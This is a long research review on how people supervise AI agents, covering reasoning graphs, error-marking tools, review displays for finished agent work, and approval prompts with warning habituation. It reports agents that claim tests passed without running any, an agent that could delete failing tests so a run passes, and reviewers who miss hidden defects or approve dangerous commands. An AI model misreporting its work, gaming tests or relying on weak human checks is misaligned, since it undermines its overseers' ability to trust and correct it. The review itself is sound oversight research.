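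The formats did not differ reliably on any single one of the nine types of mistake. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benefit extends across types, since students scored higher with the interactive versions on most of them. But each student saw only one example of each type, so these comparisons were too weak to show whether a graph helps more with, say, a missing step than with a wrong unit.

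The students could also do the arithmetic themselves, but a supervisor reading agent C's argument may not know whether the new tests cover every search function, and a clear layout won't supply that information.

### The same reasoning as text and as a graph

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing format alone. A language model mapped the argument for each answer, and the researchers' software turned that map into both a graph and a text. The graph's nodes showed short phrases, and its links were marked as supporting or opposing a statement. People could hover over a node to read its full wording, and open or close whole branches. The text contained the same information as the nodes' full wording, laid out with headings and bullet points, as chatbot answers often are.

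The 204 participants, recruited online in the United States, worked on either verbal or visual puzzles. In one kind of verbal puzzle, they read a list of a person's movements through a day and had to work out when he could have gone to the park. In the visual puzzles, they had to find the rule behind a grid of shapes and pick the missing one. Everyone did 5 easy and 10 hard puzzles, answering each one before and after seeing the reasoning. In 5 of the 15, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

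This table gives the effect of seeing a graph instead of text, in percentage points.

| Puzzles | Accepting wrong reasoning | Rejecting correct reasoning | Replacing a wrong answer with the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, all | 14.4 lower | No reliable difference | 12.7 higher |
| Verbal, hard only | 19.9 lower | No reliable difference | 18.2 higher |
| Visual, all | No reliable difference | 18.6 higher | 23.3 lower |

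On verbal puzzles, people with graphs caught more of the faulty reasoning without reliably rejecting more of the sound reasoning. They seem to have become better at telling faulty reasoning from sound, which Zhou's experiment could not establish. The benefit appeared only on the hard puzzles. The overall share of appropriate decisions changed little, because the reasoning was faulty only a third of the time. Even on hard verbal puzzles, it rose by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance (P = 0.064).

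On visual puzzles, graphs made judgement worse at both levels of difficulty. People more often rejected correct reasoning. When the reasoning was wrong, they less often ended up with the right answer. They may have accepted the wrong answer or replaced it with another wrong one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph gave people a false feeling of understanding and made faulty visual reasoning seem more credible than it was. Their results support this only in part. Their published estimates imply that people with graphs accepted wrong visual reasoning about 11 percentage points more often, but that increase was not statistically reliable. The clearest harm was that people distrusted correct reasoning too much, which a feeling of understanding doesn't explain.

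Their explanation for the reversal between verbal and visual puzzles is more persuasive and resembles cognitive fit. A verbal puzzle consists of statements that depend on one another, so each node can hold one inference and each link one dependency. But to check reasoning about a visual puzzle, people have to look at the shapes. The graph described the shapes in phrases, so people had to keep the grid in mind while reading about it. Many asked for colours or highlighting on the picture itself, as did about a quarter of those who commented on the text version. Difficulty can't explain the reversal, because graphs did harm even on easy visual puzzles.

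How much people read may also have contributed. The graphs gave people the same information as the text only if they opened every node. On visual puzzles, people spent 28.2 seconds per puzzle with graphs and 36.7 with text, so some graph users may have read only the short phrases. On verbal puzzles, the times did not differ.

People preferred the format that helped them less. With verbal puzzles, those who saw graphs were less satisfied than those who saw text, found the display harder to use and thought they had learned less. With visual puzzles, the graph users were more satisfied and found the display more engaging and helpful, although they found the work more demanding. The physicians in Houston who scorned the icon display made a similar misjudgement. One participant in the puzzle study, after seeing the AI get one thing wrong, "didn't trust the AI to give me a correct answer". This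 comment suggests that a display that exposes errors may be unpleasant to use because it reduces trust in the AI, which could explain the verbal result.

The benefit also depended on the reader. Wang and colleagues measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On verbal puzzles, the half who scored higher accepted wrong reasoning about 20 points less often with graphs, while the lower half showed no reliable change. But across both kinds of puzzle, people who scored higher also rejected more correct reasoning with graphs, so part of the effect was that they were more willing to object.

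Graphs did not help with easy verbal puzzles once the comparison text was well organised, and the grade-school problems in Zhou and colleagues' mathematics experiment are also easy for undergraduates. This makes it more likely that the summaries, colours and step controls produced much of the improvement in that experiment.

For the six agents, a graph seems worth trying when the reasoning is a long chain of statements, such as agent E's case for installing a new package. It is a poor choice when the supervisor has to check something visually. If agent B claims the payment button no longer covers the price on a phone, she needs the screenshot with the button marked. Nobody has yet tested either suggestion on agents. A graph of an argument differs from a flowchart of an agent's actions, which shows what the agent did but not why.

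### Long reasoning and automatic error marks

The arguments in these experiments were short. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) counted 2,030 sentences in 13 samples of reasoning from current models, or about 156 per sample. Their tool, ReasonDiag, shows the sentences as dots along a line, with arcs from each suspected mistake to the later steps it affects. A second view groups the steps into sections and links each step to its premises. The original text stays available beside both views.

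Software looks for the mistakes first. It divides the reasoning into sentences, picks out those with checkable claims, and uses a language model to identify the earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks facts by searching the web and logic by translating the sentences into formulas that a program can test for consistency.

In one case, a mathematics student used the tool to examine 97 steps of arithmetic. The final answer was outlined in red, which meant that it depended on a suspected mistake. She followed the red links back to a step where the model was supposed to borrow one from the thousands column but never reduced the digit. In another case, a user traced an answer about a baseball player to a statistic that the model had first qualified with "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the number as a fact, although the model had found no new evidence. Shortening a node's text could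 hide this change by dropping the qualification, just as "old files unused" drops "in the past month".

The software found 80% of the mistakes that human annotators had identified, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. At those rates, a piece of reasoning with ten mistakes would get about 26 red marks. Eight would be correct, 18 would be false alarms, and two mistakes would go unmarked. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a person can check a short list of marked sentences more easily than the whole text. This works only if the person checks those sentences and doesn't treat unmarked steps as verified. ReasonDiag fills unmarked steps in green, which may encourage people to treat them as verified.

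Sixteen people tried the tool on two pieces of reasoning and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. There was no comparison group, so we don't know whether the diagrams contributed to the ratings or whether plain text with the same sentences in red would have earned similar scores. The ratings are also weak evidence that people found more mistakes, because people in the experiment with verbal and visual puzzles often liked the wrong format.

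Users also complained about density. One said that once many lines crossed, it became "impossible to tell which node connects to which". During the design of Graphionale, one person proposed limiting graphs to three or four layers of three to five nodes each, which allows at most 20 nodes. A graph of 156 sentences must hide most of them to stay within that limit, so the choice of which to hide matters as much as how the rest are drawn.

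Highlighting important steps may help people, though perhaps not equally. In *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2016) showed participants plans drawn as nodes and links and gave them a second task to do at the same time. Highlighting the borders of certain steps improved performance on the main task, but the effect appeared only when the analysis accounted for differences in working memory.

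### Explaining a robot's decisions

A supervisor watching a machine work has less time to study an argument. She may get one brief explanation of each decision before she has to choose whether to step in. Two small experiments with simulated robots come closer to this situation.

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, Pietroianu (2024) had 40 people supervise a robot searching a burning office building. The robot estimated the moral sensitivity of each situation from factors such as the temperature, the number of victims and the time left before the building collapsed. Half the participants saw a bar chart of how the robot had reached its estimate, and half read the same information as text. Participants could intervene when they disagreed with the robot about whether it or they should make a decision.

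| Average | Bar chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (0 to 7) | 5.37 | 5.89 |
| Trust in the robot's morals (0 to 7) | 5.05 | 5.73 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 4.08 |
| Interventions per person | 0.80 | 1.10 |

Pietroianu concludes that text can enhance trust and supervision, but reports no significance tests for these outcomes. By a rough calculation from the published averages and their spread, the difference in interventions is less than one standard error, which could easily be chance. At least half of the people in each group never intervened. The averages for moral trust are also weak evidence for text, since the median was slightly higher with the bar chart (6.00 against 5.94).

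The difference in trust in the robot's ability is larger, at more than two standard errors, but the groups weren't comparable. Everyone in the bar-chart group took part before anyone in the text group. Thirteen people in the text group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with one in the bar-chart group, and the text group was already more inclined to trust technology. Pietroianu notes these differences but didn't have time to adjust for them.

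Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because the benefit of more trust or more interventions depends on whether the robot is right. Neither measure shows whether people intervened at the right moments, so the thesis can't establish which format a supervisor should have.

In the US Army Research Laboratory study *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated ground vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. The second group also saw the reasons for its behaviour, shown as the parts of the terrain that helped or hindered it. The third group saw all of this plus predictions and their uncertainty.

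For agent E, the first display might show "waiting", and the second "waiting because of a version conflict". The third might add "the new package will probably fix the conflict but could break the payment page". The three displays correspond to the three parts of situation awareness, so Boyce and colleagues expected awareness to improve with each addition.

Situation awareness, measured by questions about what the vehicle was doing, did not improve reliably, and workload did not differ reliably either. Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw reasons without predictions. These results don't support the conclusion in the report's abstract that such displays have the potential to improve soldiers' situation awareness. However, with 45 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

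In this experiment, each group's display contained information that the previous group's did not. If the third group had done better, the cause could have been the predictions themselves, regardless of how they were displayed. The firefighting thesis gave every group the same information, but its method of assigning people to groups was weak.

### Reasoning that may not explain the answer

In all these displays, a supervisor looks for mistakes in the reasons the system gives. She may also want to know why the system gave its answer or chose its action, but written reasoning is a less reliable guide to that. Earlier researchers have found mismatches between models' final answers and the accompanying reasoning. Many commercial chatbots also summarise the reasoning or hide parts of it.

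Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. They took reasoning by two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on simple word problems. To find the real influences, they deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. An earlier sentence c counts as influencing a later sentence t if

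M(question, all sentences before t) differs in meaning from M(question, the same sentences without c),

where M is the next sentence the model writes. They turned off the random variation in the model's writing, so only the deletion could cause a change.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. In each question, one later sentence and four earlier ones were marked, and exactly one of the four had influenced the later sentence. People also saw how the later sentence would begin without the influential one. They picked the influential sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did a background in science or experience with AI.

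Agreement among readers didn't reliably indicate the right answer either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the people chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of them. The abstract gives 42% for questions with high agreement, which is impossible with 25 questions. Scores also varied by model. People scored 38% with DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% with Qwen-3, slightly worse than they would have done by guessing.

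One question concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the model's reasoning later included the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," influenced this one. Without it, the model planned what to find first instead. Deleting the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, which seems the more obvious candidate, changed nothing.

This example also shows a limit of the test. The original question mentions 60 metres too, so the model could still read the number there after the deletion. A model can therefore use a sentence without needing it. The test also measured changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer, and those changes may only mean that the model did the steps in a different order. So the test shows that readers are poor at judging which sentences shape the rest of the text, even when the problem is easy, but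 not that the models reached their answers for hidden reasons.

This matters especially for the graphs, because in both Graphionale and ReasonDiag a language model decides which statements support which by reading them much as a person would. The links show what would justify a conclusion, not what caused the system to reach it. A supervisor who sees an arrow from "the old tests are redundant" to "it is safe to delete them" could easily assume that redundancy is why agent C wants to delete the files.

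Suppose two of the old tests are failing, and agent C actually made its request because the test run would pass without them. All five statements in its argument could still be true. Neither the paragraph nor the graph would reveal the problem, and ReasonDiag would have nothing to mark.

Agent C's motive matters little if the supervisor only wants to know whether these files are safe to delete, because she can check that herself. It matters a great deal if she is deciding whether to let agent C delete files without asking in future, because an agent that removes failing tests may do it again when the tests are needed. For that decision she needs evidence from outside the reasoning, such as which tests were failing when agent C made its request.

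Levy and colleagues recommend investigating written reasoning instead of assuming it is accurate, and their deletion method is one way to do so. Software could remove the sentence about redundant tests, run agent C again from that point and check whether it still asks to delete the files. Removing each of the 97 steps in turn would take 97 reruns. But if agent C had two reasons and either was enough, removing one at a time would make both look irrelevant. Removing every pair of steps would reveal them but take 4,656 reruns.

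## Presenting an agent's finished work for review

Few supervisors will rerun an agent to find out which of its reasons mattered. They usually come back to a finished task and decide whether to accept the result based on what the screen shows. Several recent experiments study this decision, most of them small and most using real agents' output.

### What the reviewer receives

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system, has an agent that works in a web browser. The user can watch, take over, or do something else. A user who returns to a finished task sees the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, a series of screenshots, and a final answer with a short account of how the agent got there. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

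It matters which of these parts the agent wrote. Software captures the screenshots as the agent works, but the agent writes the summaries and the final answer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with their action logs in 5,115 sessions with real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. This figure is low partly because each claim could match only one action. Four claims could cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7%, even if one of them was "I updated all 20 tests".

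The individual cases are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" when its log contained only file reads and text searches. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log showed no such step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. These were claims that simple text matching could not settle, so the share of all claims with support may well be higher. They also found that when an agent had departed from its plan, its message tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

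### The aquarium passes

A reviewer who distrusts the final message can read the full record instead. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, report three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. One task was to find out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. The calculation is simple:

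saving = 4 × price of one day's tickets for the family − price of the annual passes.

Any mistake in a ticket price is multiplied by four in the saving. If the agent guesses the older child's ticket $3 too low, the calculated saving will be $12 too low.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed this, and none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residents can get different prices. Two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

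Ticket prices also varied from day to day. Of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices. The question didn't specify which to use, so checking the website could not settle it. The person who asked the question had to be made aware of the choice before they could make it.

Nothing on the screen looked broken in these cases. The estimate was one detail in a long record that people found repetitive and tiring to read. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the record only if something seemed unlikely. One person noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". In another task, a person believed a log entry that recorded three items in an online shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

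The study had no second display for comparison, so it can't show that a shorter record would have prevented these mistakes. Because people could also change the plan and try again, the error rates describe the person and the agent working together.

### A flowchart, citations and a list of requirements

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter formats. The first was a flowchart with a node for each important action and arrows showing the order. The second was a paragraph about the answer and the process, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots as citations. The third was a two-part list of requirements and assumptions. Requirements were conditions that a correct answer had to meet, such as a train ticket being for a Friday. Assumptions were choices the agent had made without being asked, such as choosing a museum membership on the basis that the family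 would bring no guests.

Twelve people, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were right. All three formats included highlighted screenshots, and the full record was still available. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Format | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
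|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Linked citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process". But an agent can execute a step of a reasonable process badly. In the first study, an agent collecting tuna appetizers from a recipe site often failed to scroll down to the examples in the appetizer section. A flowchart of that work might read "open the site, find the appetizers, save the recipes", which is also what a careful person would do. The node for finding the appetizers would look the same whether or not the agent scrolled.

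A diagram of the process can reveal a step that the agent skipped. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) gave 20 people a workflow diagram to use when reviewing an agent's finished work. In one task, the agent should have updated three sheets of a spreadsheet, and a participant caught the omission because the diagram had only two branches. Checking only the output succeeded in one of ten sessions. But participants chose how to check, so those who looked only at the output may also have been less careful.

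The list of requirements did best in the Magentic-UI comparison. People using it accepted all 12 correct answers, so it did not succeed by making them reject everything. But each format was tested on its own three questions. Two of the list's questions were about finding gyms, while one of the flowchart's was about files for the dog genome. If the gym questions were easier to check, the list would have looked better than it was.

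The scoring was also uneven. People could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers counted this as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other formats. People also spent about two minutes longer per task with the list and turned to the full record more often (eight times, against four with the flowchart and two with citations), so some of the list's advantage may have come from the extra reading. The study is a good source of ideas for a display, but its results can't be used to rank the three formats.

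### More confidence without more errors found

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a combined design around the list. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot in the full record. A new group of 12 people each reviewed four finished tasks with this design and four with a display close to Magentic-UI's ordinary record. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, and half of the agent's answers were wrong.

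Overall accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements correct) to 77% (37 of 48).

| Measure | Ordinary record | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence after rejecting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

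People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy improved only because of right answers that two people had rejected when using the ordinary record.

The combined design made reviewers' confidence less useful for catching errors, a problem that accuracy scores alone would not reveal. With the ordinary record, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one. A team could have used that doubt, for instance by sending every hesitant approval to a second reviewer. With the combined design, people were about equally confident in both cases, so the same rule would have missed most of the errors.

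All of these estimates are uncertain. Each effect size below is the difference divided by the typical spread of the scores. The effect size for accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, which allows for moderate harm or a large benefit. For confidence after accepting a wrong answer, it was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the increase could be almost nothing or very large. People also found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but the interval for that effect size (−1.54 to 0.12) includes no difference.

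*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different design. Its tool picks out the web pages that an agent's answer depends on and opens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place. In one example, the agent had looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and a reviewer could see the highlighted location and change it on the spot. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with the tool and half with a conventional display of the answer, source links and steps.

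On tasks that people got right, the tool cut the average time from 168 seconds to 130. Confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. The share of tasks answered correctly rose from 75% to 82%, though this increase could be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, people using the tool still failed to submit the right one in about a third of cases.

### Where a check mark comes from

The way the researchers produced the check marks may partly explain the extra confidence in the third Magentic-UI study. They prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent had not met still got a green check mark if the account listed it as met.

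Suppose an agent claims to have copied every customer record but has skipped 40. If the display repeats the claim as "All records copied ✓", the check mark adds no evidence but makes the claim look as if it has been checked. The supervisor may then spend her time on the items without check marks and not check the false claim. One participant complained that the check marks made the system seem "100% confident".

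Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that wrongly confirmed requirements might have raised confidence, but they did not test this separately. The combined design also added highlights, links and explanations, any of which could make a person feel well informed. Confidence also rose with HANSEL, whose published description includes no check marks. Researchers could separate the causes by testing the combined design with its check marks, without them, and with check marks based on an independent inspection.

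An independent inspection of agent D's work could count the records in both databases and compare a sample of them. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested a related idea on agents instead of reviewers. Checking what a run had achieved reduced agents' incorrect claims about the outcome by 0.28 on a pooled score across 144 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). The check made no difference for one model that already reported its results cautiously. Better models may therefore need such checks less, but a supervisor can't assume that her model is one of them.

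### Silent and visible failures

Even a check that the agent had no part in can mislead a reviewer if it covers too little. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the last two it had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

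People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In 34 of the 43 misses, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The easiest task was to total each member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The defective code ignored refunds as well. For a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund, the total should be zero, but the code gave $50. A test with a cancelled charge would give the right total, so the reviewer had to think of refunds to find the defect.

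Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 cases.

| Where the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
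| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, people never tested a risk specific to the task. They were active, and some asked the agent to check its own work, but they did not think about which requirement the code might break. A display that listed the untested requirements would help them do this. It would do less for the nine people who saw or produced evidence of the defect and still handed over the code.

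Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness better indicated whether they had caught a silent defect than their confidence did. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Reviewers also spent longer on the task when they caught a defect (10.8 minutes) than when they missed it (5.8 minutes), though they probably spent some of that time fixing the code.

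Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily identified the visible failures, but they give no detection rate. Nobody could hand over the code until the checks passed, so a visible failure was very hard to ignore. Many software teams arrange their work the same way, but the study doesn't show how often people would act on a failed check they were free to skip.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a supervisor who has just dealt with one agent's error will be alert when reviewing the next result and much less alert for the one after that.

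### What a review display should contain

The aquarium task shows what the ordinary record left out. A review display for this task could list everything the answer depends on, with unsettled items first. This version is a mock-up based on the problems people had.

| The answer depends on | What the agent did | What the reviewer can open or change |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket price for the 5-year-old | Did not find it, used an estimate | The pages it searched |
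| Where the family lives | Assumed outside Washington State | Switch to resident prices |
| Day of each visit | Assumed one price for all four visits | Choose dates, or use an average |
| Price of the annual passes | Found it | The page, with the price highlighted |

Reviewers could have caught the most common error from the first row, without reading the record. The next two rows are choices for the family to make, and the reviewer should be able to change them and see the new saving. Several participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked for this. They also valued seeing what the agent had failed to find. Of the three short formats, only the requirement list showed this.

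"Not found" needs its own label because an agent can turn a failed search into a confident answer. In the third Magentic-UI study, one question asked for the best-rated Isabelle Adjani film that met certain conditions. The agent answered that no film did, but the right answer was *Nosferatu the Vampyre*. A reviewer could treat "none exists" very differently from "none found on the two pages that loaded". It can also help to show reviewers when an answer has no supporting pages. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that named a wheelchair-accessible bar from its general knowledge. A list of supporting pages for that answer would be empty, so a reviewer could easily see that it didn't come from a web page.

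For the six agents, the supervisor also needs to see what each check covered. The display for agent B could show "12 tests passed, none includes a refund" instead of "all tests passed". Each claim about a result should link to the action that verified it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking claims that have no such action, which would have flagged the agent that reported passing tests without running any. Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing related edits as a single set of changes, so the reviewer can judge them side by side. For agent B, that would put the new refund code next to the code that calculates the total.

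The full record should stay one click away, with each item linked to the relevant place in it. Most of the record helps little in checking the answer. When Zhang and colleagues labelled 96 records of web agents, only about a quarter of the steps contained evidence for the answer. But their software missed 14% of the pages that human readers considered evidence, so a reviewer who sees only what the software selects will sometimes miss relevant evidence.

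Producing these lists reliably may be the hardest part. In the second and third Magentic-UI studies, people prepared the highlights and lists by hand, and software doing the same job could make mistakes. Requirements are easier to list because the supervisor and the agent can agree on them before work starts, which also prevents the agent from dropping a requirement it later fails to meet. Assumptions mostly arise during the work, and an agent can't report an assumption it doesn't recognize. Two participants in the third study were reasonably suspicious when the list of assumptions was short or empty. A second system that compares the answer with the original question might find some of the missing assumptions, but the supervisor would still have to supply those that depend on facts only she knows, such as where the family lives.

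## Asking for approval and giving warnings

A supervisor who finds a mistake in finished work can often have the agent redo it. Agent C's request to delete the old test files lets her prevent a mistake instead, provided she gives it some thought before she clicks. Suppose the request looks like this:

> Agent C wants to run `rm -r tests/search_old`. These files are redundant, so this is safe.
>
> **[Yes]** [Yes, and don't ask again] [No]

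An AI agent may ask its supervisor to approve a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. To answer well, the supervisor has to notice that this request differs from the routine ones, read it, understand what she could lose, and decide whether to approve it. The largest experiments on these steps concern computer security warnings, which interrupt people in much the same way. Evidence on approving the actions of AI agents is newer, and much of it comes from a company that sells such an agent.

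### Noticing that this request is different

The supervisor will see the box, because agent C has stopped until she answers. But she may see it as just like the last 50. Psychologists call this habituation, a response that weakens as something keeps recurring.

Habituation to warnings can begin almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain scans and mouse tracking to study how people respond to security warnings. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, reprints their finding that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped dramatically by the second time people saw a warning. People habituated less to warnings that changed their appearance.

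Some of the same researchers then ran a longer study. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

Their second experiment measured behaviour over three weeks, as 102 students downloaded and ranked apps from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a box listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had tested them on the list. Students who always saw the same design rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at the start and 55% at the end. For students whose box kept changing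 its colours, symbols or animation, the rate fell from 87% to 76%.

The statistical model shows how the decline builds up. For a typical student who saw the fixed design,

log odds of rejecting = 2.08 − 0.027 × number of warnings already seen.

Students saw about 4.7 warnings a day, or 71 in 15 days. The formula gives an 89% chance of rejecting a dangerous app at the start and 54% after 71 warnings. With the changing design, each warning lowered the log odds of rejection by only 0.012, so the chance after 71 warnings would be about 77%.

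At the end, the students still rated the dangerous permissions as very worrying (6.0 out of 7), so they still knew which ones mattered. Many had probably stopped reading the list, but others may have kept reading and learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule.

Someone with six agents could get 71 requests in a morning, without a night's rest between batches. Changing the look of every box would slow habituation but not stop it, and a hundred moving boxes a day would be tiresome. It seems better to reserve one distinctive layout for irreversible actions. Vance and colleagues did not test this, but an earlier experiment they summarise shows why it might help. After people had clicked through the same box many times in quick succession, only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed.

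### Reading it and understanding the consequence

People also decide quickly. Half the time, users of Google's Chrome browser responded to a warning about an insecure connection within 2.1 seconds, according to *Improving SSL Warnings*, in which Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe how they redesigned the warning. At four words a second, that is enough time to read about eight words. The warning appears when the browser can't confirm that a connection is private, which may mean that somebody between the user and the website is reading the traffic.

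The old text said that the server had "presented a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted". The new text began "Your connection is not private" and said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card numbers. Felt and colleagues tested the new text and the text from four existing browsers in short surveys with 7,537 responses.

The new wording helped a little. When asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email, 49% of people who saw the new text correctly chose "a hacker might read your email" over "your computer might get malware", compared with 38% of those who saw the old Chrome text. With only two answers to choose from, the first group did no better than guessing and the second did worse. Another question asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either text, only 18%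 chose bank statements, and most chose "all of the above".

Felt and colleagues attribute this partly to conflicting advice that warnings should be short and free of technical terms but also specific about the danger. They chose to keep theirs short. A request to delete files can more easily be specific, because software can list the files and show whether a copy exists, whereas a browser can't detect whether anyone is actually eavesdropping on the connection.

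### Choosing between the buttons

The redesign also made the safe option a bright blue button and put the option to continue behind a plain "Advanced" link. To separate the effects of text and design, Felt and colleagues showed different versions to people using early releases of Chrome.

| Text | Design | Share who heeded the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
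| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Each version appeared more than 4,000 times. The new text alone added 1.2 points, which could be due to chance, and the new design added another 26. The yellow background was probably more conspicuous than the grey one, but it did worse. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. Most people see this warning once a month or less, so they have little chance to get used to it.

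The redesign therefore changed what people did far more than what they understood. Felt and colleagues could not tell real attacks from harmless faults, such as a badly configured website, so they could not determine whether people made better decisions. People may have become equally reluctant to continue in both cases. The design clearly made people more willing to object, but it may not have raised d′, their ability to tell the two cases apart.

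For browser warnings, that may be good enough, because people usually lose little by giving up on a web page. But a supervisor who refuses every request leaves six agents idle. Making "No" the prominent button makes sense when an agent asks to delete something permanently, but it would be a nuisance when an agent asks to run tests. Hiding the other option can also frustrate people. In an earlier study of a warning that took several clicks to dismiss, some participants asked to switch browsers because they found the warning too complex.

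In another experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, people ignored risky warnings less often when the buttons appeared in a random order. Fixed positions help a supervisor remember which agent is which, but they also let her click "Yes" without looking. Shuffling the buttons could make her approve something she meant to refuse, so it would be safer to move "Yes" only on the rare, irreversible requests.

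### How often people approve agents' actions

People who supervise coding agents approve nearly every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Both articles promote a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automatic check.

Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may think harder about plans than about single commands, but people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, and they rarely have a reason to prefer an alternative to a single routine command.

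Anthropic got more direct evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including all but six of those that testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

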